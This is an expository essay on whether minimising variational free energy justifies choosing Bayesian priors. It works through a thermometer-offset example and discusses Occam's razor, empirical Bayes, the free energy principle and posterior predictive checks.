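A penalised complexity prior works well as a hyperprior. Without refitting the model, the technician can use the reduction formulas to score each value of σ and then average the evidence over the exponential prior, instead of picking the variance with the lowest free energy. This gives the 0.13 nats found earlier, which, unlike the 0.29 nats from the best variance, accounts for her uncertainty about σ.

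Reference priors are useful for parameters that every candidate model shares. If the technician did not know the standard deviation σ of the noise, she could give it the reference prior, with density proportional to 1/σ, in both the model with an offset and the one without. The prior's arbitrary height would cancel from the ratio of the two evidences. The offset would still need a proper prior, because only one of the models has it.

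In *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, Bickel (2020) multiplies each parameter value's probability under any default prior by exp(−κS), where S is the entropy of the data distribution at that value and κ is 1 by default. If a hidden die has 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides, equal prior probabilities become 37%, 25%, 19%, 12% and 7%. He reasons that a process building dice at random would need more coincidences to make one with more sides. The adjustment doesn't change the prior for the thermometer, because the readings have the same noise, and so the same entropy, whatever the offset.

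## Whether low free energy justifies a prior

Log evidence cannot justify a rule that works by maximising it, so choosing priors by free energy needs another justification. How strong that justification must be depends on the claim. The strongest claim is that minimising free energy is a rule that can supply a first prior to someone who has no relevant beliefs. A more modest claim is that it is a sound rule for revising a prior within a family of candidates chosen before seeing the data. The weakest is that it is a useful heuristic that often leads to good models but doesn't settle what anyone ought to believe.

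### Bayes' rule already compares models by their evidence

The most direct argument for the method is that it uses only ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Anyone who accepts Bayes' rule must update their odds between two models by the ratio of the models' evidences, and so must accept the complexity penalty that comes with that ratio.

A modeller can also favour simple models through the prior odds. *It's all in your head* (2026) recounts how Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys did this in 1921 by giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities. Later Bayesians described the automatic penalty contained in the evidence. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls both of these Occam's razors. Jaynes added that Bayes' theorem sometimes contradicts Ockham, because it accounts for circumstances Ockham never considered.

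Free energy includes the automatic Occam's razor but not the prior odds between models. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) notes that when two models fit about equally well, the simpler one is often more probable, but that this also depends on the prior odds, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Low free energy can therefore justify revising the probabilities of models that already have priors, but it cannot provide a first prior.

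### Prediction and overfitting

Evidence also has a meaning in terms of prediction. As Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out, the log evidence of readings taken one at a time is a sum of predictive scores:

ln p(y) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term scores a prediction made from the earlier readings alone, so fitting a reading the model has already used does not improve its score. Low free energy therefore offers some protection against overfitting, as long as the prior is fixed. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the evidence can outperform cross-validation while using only the training data.

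The same paper shows that the model with the highest evidence may not predict new data best. The sum explains how this can happen. Suppose the first of the ten readings from the second thermometer was 0.5, the same as their average. A prior variance of 1 gives a log evidence 4.44 nats higher than a prior variance of 10,000, but 4.20 of those nats come from the first reading, which the broad prior predicted very vaguely. The other nine readings add about a quarter of a nat. After all ten, the two models predict an eleventh reading almost equally well, with means of 0.45 and 0.50 and nearly the same spread.

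Evidence measures how well a prior predicts all the data, starting from the first reading. Someone who only wants to use the posterior cares about predicting the next reading, and two priors whose log evidence differs by 4.44 nats can give posteriors that predict it almost equally well.

### The cost of computing

Da Costa and colleagues give a different reason to keep complexity low. They describe it as a proxy for how much computation inference requires and, through Landauer's principle, how much energy it uses. The principle sets the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat at room temperature. For the technician's 0.85 nats of complexity, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a tiny fraction of what any real computer would use.

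Complexity is also a poor guide to how long a calculation takes, because it depends only on the prior and the posterior, not on how hard the posterior is to compute. In a clustering problem with 100 observations, summing over every possible assignment would be infeasible even if the posterior were close to the prior.

In *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) distinguish two quantities called free energy. One is a trade-off between the usefulness of a decision and the information processing it requires, for agents with limited resources. The weight on processing reflects how limited the agent is, and experimenters can relate the amount of processing to reaction and planning times. The other is variational free energy, which does not start from any limit on resources.

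Saving computation is a good reason to use a model that runs faster, but it does not make the model's prior more credible. If it were the reason to penalise complexity, the right penalty would depend on the speed of the computer, and the technician would need a different prior after buying a faster laptop.

### From persistence to a norm of belief

The most ambitious defence of choosing priors this way rests on the free energy principle, according to which anything that persists behaves as if it were minimising free energy. If that is true, perhaps a reasoner ought to minimise free energy too.

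Da Costa and colleagues divide the world into an agent, its environment and a boundary between them, and treat the joint probability distribution of all three as the generative model. The more probable the agent's internal changes and actions are under this distribution, the higher the evidence for the model. They call this a tautology, and it is one, because the model is defined to describe how the agent and its surroundings behave.

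A norm of belief must be one that a believer can break. The technician with a prior variance of 1 and a colleague with a prior variance of 10,000 both persist, so the principle describes both, with a different model for each. Gottwald and Braun observe that such models apply to any system with inputs and outputs, even a particle trapped by a physical potential. They suggest treating free energy as a language for describing behaviour rather than a theory that explains it. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston presents the principle as a mathematical equivalence that allows an exact description of a brain's dynamics as inference at a suitable scale. He remarks in a note that in Bayesian inference "there is no truth pointing".

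Getting from the mathematics to a norm would require experiments showing that brains really carry out this kind of inference, and then an argument that they are right to do so. Schwarz argues that the principle does not help with the first step, because even if organisms must stay in states typical of their kind, this does not support any particular account of perception or action. He also points out that typical states are not always desirable. Most offspring of many insects die very young, but they do not try to die, and animals seek mating even where it is rare.

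A defender can reply that the principle leaves room for error, because an organism approaches the posterior only over time, and at any moment its beliefs may diverge from what its model implies. This gives a standard for judging posteriors, but the standard takes the model as given, including the prior.

A better reply appeals to natural selection, since creatures with badly wrong priors about falling rocks would have left few descendants. This is a reasonable argument for trusting priors about matters that affected our ancestors' survival, but not for trusting priors about thermometers. Inaccurate priors can also survive selection if they lead to useful behaviour. If failing to flee from a predator is a hundred times as harmful as fleeing from nothing, an animal should flee even when the chance of a predator is only 2%. An animal that mistakenly puts the chance at 50% will flee too, and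 survive just as often.

### A prior chosen after the data

The oldest objection to the method is that a prior chosen after seeing the data is not a prior, and that using one violates Conditionalization. Someone who had no beliefs about the offset before the readings breaks no rule of updating by choosing a prior afterwards, because she had no beliefs to update, but she does violate Conditionalization if she keeps choosing new priors.

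The technician held the prior mean at zero and chose a prior variance of 0.15 from ten readings that averaged 0.5. Suppose ten more readings also average 0.5. If she keeps that prior and updates her estimate with the new readings, her estimate of the offset becomes 0.375 degrees. If she instead chooses the variance again from all 20 readings, she gets a variance of 0.20 and an estimate of 0.40 degrees. With a prior fixed in advance, she would get the same estimate whether she analysed the readings in one batch or two.

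No single prior could have produced her scores, either. Before taking any readings, she could find the best prior variance between 0 and 1 for each possible average of ten readings, and note the probability density that prior gives to the average. These densities integrate to 1.58, whereas a probability distribution would integrate to 1. Correcting this by dividing by 1.58 subtracts 0.46 nats from each of her log scores. For the second thermometer, that turns the fitted prior's lead of 0.29 nats over "exactly 0" into a deficit of 0.17.

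The usual defence is that fitting the prior approximates a legitimate calculation, which places a hyperprior, fixed in advance, over the same candidate priors. Several results support this. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, gave conditions under which the posteriors from the two methods merge as data accumulate. *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors* (2015) showed that both posteriors concentrate around the truth at the same rate.

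These results are reassuring about estimates, but they do not single out the prior with the highest evidence. Rizzelli and colleagues point out that in ordinary cases the posteriors from all smooth priors merge to a first approximation. They therefore make a finer comparison and find that the fitted prior behaves like the member of the family that gives the true parameter value the highest density. If the second thermometer's true offset is 0.5 degrees, that member has a variance of 0.25, the square of the offset. With more readings of this one thermometer, the technician would get closer to this prior, which nobody could have chosen in advance without knowing the true offset.

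The finer result also excludes a true offset of zero, which is the case that matters most for pruning. In that case, the prior density at zero grows without limit as the prior variance shrinks, and the fitted prior converges to a single point. Rizzelli and colleagues treat this case as degenerate, and their result about matching posteriors does not apply to it.

The defence is strongest when many cases share a prior, as with the forty thermometers. For one thermometer and ten readings, it would be better to do the calculation with the hyperprior than to use the shortcut.

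### A dogma that fits has no complexity

Complexity depends only on how far the data move a reasoner from her prior, so it is zero for someone who was already certain of an intricate theory. Her free energy is higher only if the theory fits the data badly, which lowers accuracy.

Suppose 20 tosses of a coin produce an irregular sequence of heads and tails. Under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, this sequence has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, so the free energy is 20 ln 2, or 13.86 nats. Under the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence, the probability is 1. Neither hypothesis has any parameters to learn, so both have zero complexity, but the second has perfect accuracy and therefore a free energy of zero. The difference of 13.86 nats in its favour is far more than the usual threshold of 3.

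The free energy is calculated correctly here, but the comparison ignores that the same person could have proposed 2²⁰ such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. Suppose she gives the fair coin a prior probability of ½ and spreads the other ½ evenly over these sequences. After the tosses, only one of the exact hypotheses is still possible. Its prior probability was 2²⁰ times smaller than the fair coin's, which exactly cancels its advantage. The two are now equally probable, so the tosses have not changed the odds between "the coin is fair" and "some sequence was fixed in advance".

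Extending the sequences to a 21st toss gives the same result. Two exact hypotheses would match the first 20 tosses, one predicting heads next and the other tails, and together they would predict no better than a fair coin.

A sensible analyst would exclude such a hypothesis, as a defender may point out, but she would be relying on her own judgement rather than on its free energy. Sometimes she should include it. If a friend had written down the sequence before the tosses, the 13.86 nats would be excellent evidence that the friend knew something about the coin. The free energies are the same whether the friend wrote it down before or after the tosses.

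Duersch and Catanach's penalty for describing a prior would also remove the advantage. An irregular sequence of 20 tosses takes about 20 bits, or 13.86 nats, to write down. But that penalty is another prior over models, and it depends on the language used for the description.

### How to divide and count models

The set of candidates affects the result even when every model in it is reasonable. For the second thermometer, "exactly 0" beats "some offset" by 0.06 nats if the prior variance is 1. Suppose the technician splits "some offset" into two models, one for positive offsets and one for negative, each with its half of the normal prior rescaled to integrate to 1. The model for positive offsets beats "exactly 0" by 0.56 nats, because it puts no probability on negative values. A different model now comes first, although the readings and the technician's expectations about the size of an offset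 haven't changed.

If she gives every model on the list the same prior probability, splitting one model into two also changes her posterior probabilities, lowering that of no offset from 52% to 35%. She can keep it at 52% by splitting that model's prior probability too, giving 25% to each half. This is the right correction, but she needs a prior over models to make it.

Counting equivalent models separately causes a similar problem. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the prior probability of a class of equivalent models is the sum of its members' probabilities. An equal prior over individual models therefore favours classes with many members, such as those with many hidden variables. For instance, there are 120 ways to assign five labels to five interchangeable hidden causes. If a search lists each labelling as a separate model, their combined prior is 120 times that of a model that appears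 once, an advantage of 4.8 nats before any data are considered.

Da Costa and colleagues want priors that give equivalent models the same probability and similar models similar probabilities, and preferably priors over whole classes. They acknowledge that this is difficult. The usual measures of divergence become infinite when two models have different sets of parameters, however similar the models are.

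The Jeffreys prior gives a partial answer within a single family of models. Balasubramanian (2008), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, interprets it as uniform over the probability distributions that the parameters describe, rather than over the parameters themselves, so renaming or rescaling the parameters makes no difference. But it does not settle which families to compare, and Abbott and Machta found that it can do badly in large models.

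### Simplicity, prediction and truth

Even if an analyst has chosen and counted the candidates fairly, she may still ask whether a simpler model with the lowest free energy is more likely to be true or only more useful.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity as an aid to prediction. They relied on the theorem behind AIC, which describes how fitting extra parameters also fits more of the noise. A simpler model can therefore predict better without being closer to the truth. For example, if a thermometer's true offset is 0.1 degrees and its readings have random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a model with no offset is false. But using that model adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error of a new reading, while using the average of ten readings as the offset adds 0.10. The average predicts better only after more than 100 readings.

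This defence does not transfer directly to free energy, which approximates the probability of the data rather than the accuracy of a fitted model. But in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) Sober also describes cases in which simplicity bears on truth, because the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. If two students hand in identical essays, a common source explains the match much better than coincidence. This explanation is convincing because of background knowledge about how students write essays, not because of a general link between simplicity and truth.

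*Reality as Simplicity* (2009) makes the point more generally with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method outperforms any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Occam's razor therefore does not follow from Bayes' rule without assumptions about which problems are likely to arise. Some of these assumptions concern language, since an equation may be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. A prior therefore reflects choices of representation as well as scientific knowledge, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it.

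The philosopher Roger White argued in 2005 that a preference for simplicity requires a much weaker assumption than that the world is probably simple. The coin example illustrates how weak that assumption may be. Suppose all 20 tosses land heads, and the technician had given a two-headed coin a prior probability of only one in a thousand. A two-headed coin is now about 1,050 times as probable as a fair one. To reach this result, she only had to think two-headed coins were much more common than coins bound to produce one particular irregular sequence, even if both were rare.

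In 2009 Michael Huemer examined four accounts of why parsimony counts in favour of scientific theories, and argued that none extends naturally to philosophical disputes such as whether the mind is physical. One account, that a more flexible theory could have accommodated more possible data, is close to the reasoning behind free energy. That account gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two theories that assign the same probabilities to the same data. Likewise, when the technician describes one offset as the sum of two errors, the description becomes more complicated but the evidence does not change.

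Kevin Kelly defends simplicity by arguing that starting with the simpler answer minimises the number of times an inquirer might, at worst, have to change her mind on the way to the truth. Suppose the technician must always give her current answer, and that, leaving random errors aside, any real offset will eventually show up in the readings. If she says "no offset" until one appears, she will change her mind at most once. If she starts with "some offset" and none appears, she must eventually switch to "no offset" or risk being wrong forever. A very small offset could then turn up and make her switch back. Avoiding extra reversals is a good reason to adopt a simple hypothesis for now, but it does not make the hypothesis more probable.

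### Checking a prior instead of ranking it

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, question ranking models by probability. They say that every model used in social science is false, so most statisticians do not believe any of their candidates is exactly right. They see a prior as one of the model's assumptions, which need not represent anybody's beliefs. Its purpose is to make the estimates less sensitive to accidents of the data, and statisticians can test it along with the rest of the model.

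They recommend *posterior predictive checks*, which have three steps:

1. Fit the model and draw parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one.
3. Compare the simulated data with the real data, preferably in a graph.

If the real data differ systematically from data simulated from the model, the model has a fault, even if nobody has a better one. Ranking models by free energy cannot reveal this fault, because some model always comes first. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) connects comparing real data with simulated data to Karl Popper's view that scientists should subject their claims to strong tests.

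Gelman and Shalizi's examples come from their own applied work. One project modelled how income affects voting in each US state, at first assuming the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model fitted poorly. A model with a different effect for each state showed that rich and poor voters differ more in how they vote in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. Another project studied the redrawing of electoral districts, starting from the usual assumption that redrawing shifts partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph again showed a poor fit, and the revised model showed that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party.

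In both projects, the researchers thought of the better model only after they saw how the first one failed. This strongly supports checking models, because a search by free energy would have stayed within the original candidates. It is not evidence that free energy would have ranked the models wrongly once the better one had been proposed.

Checks can also miss faults in a model. The perfect thermometer's readings were noisier in hot water, with an average squared error nine times as large in the hot baths as in ice water. A check would expose the fault in a model with constant noise and no offsets, because fewer than one in a thousand data sets simulated from that model would have a ratio that high. But the model that gives each hot bath its own offset would pass the same check, because its offsets reproduce the extra scatter. The hypothesis that a coin must land in exactly the observed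 sequence passes every check against those 20 tosses, and only new tosses could expose it. Statisticians also disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough to be useful.

When two models both seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that contains both. One study used surveys from Norway and Sweden to test whether voters choose the party closest to their own views or favour parties further out on their side. Gelman and Shalizi would rather let both considerations influence the same voter. For the technician, this would mean keeping the offset in the model and estimating it, without asking whether it is exactly zero. Her estimate would then hardly depend on the width of a broad prior, unlike the odds that the offset is exactly zero. But a larger model still needs a prior, and the choice of prior will matter again if the model has many parameters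 and little data.

### Which claim the arguments support

Minimising free energy does not work as a rule for choosing first priors. It already requires a set of candidate priors and a prior over them, and the coin example shows that without limits on both, it will favour whichever candidate best fits the observed data.

Minimising variational free energy is well justified as a rule for revising priors when the analyst fixes the candidates in advance and can give reasons for their prior probabilities. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* compares this kind of selection to science, in which a researcher states a few hypotheses, collects data without strongly favouring any of them, and then finds the one that best explains the results. The comparison holds only if the hypotheses are stated before the data are collected.

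In many applications, the candidate priors do not reflect anyone's beliefs about the parameters. An engineer who prunes a neural network, for example, usually has no beliefs about its individual weights. In such cases, low free energy is a heuristic, and the engineer should judge the pruned network by how well it predicts data not used to choose the prior.
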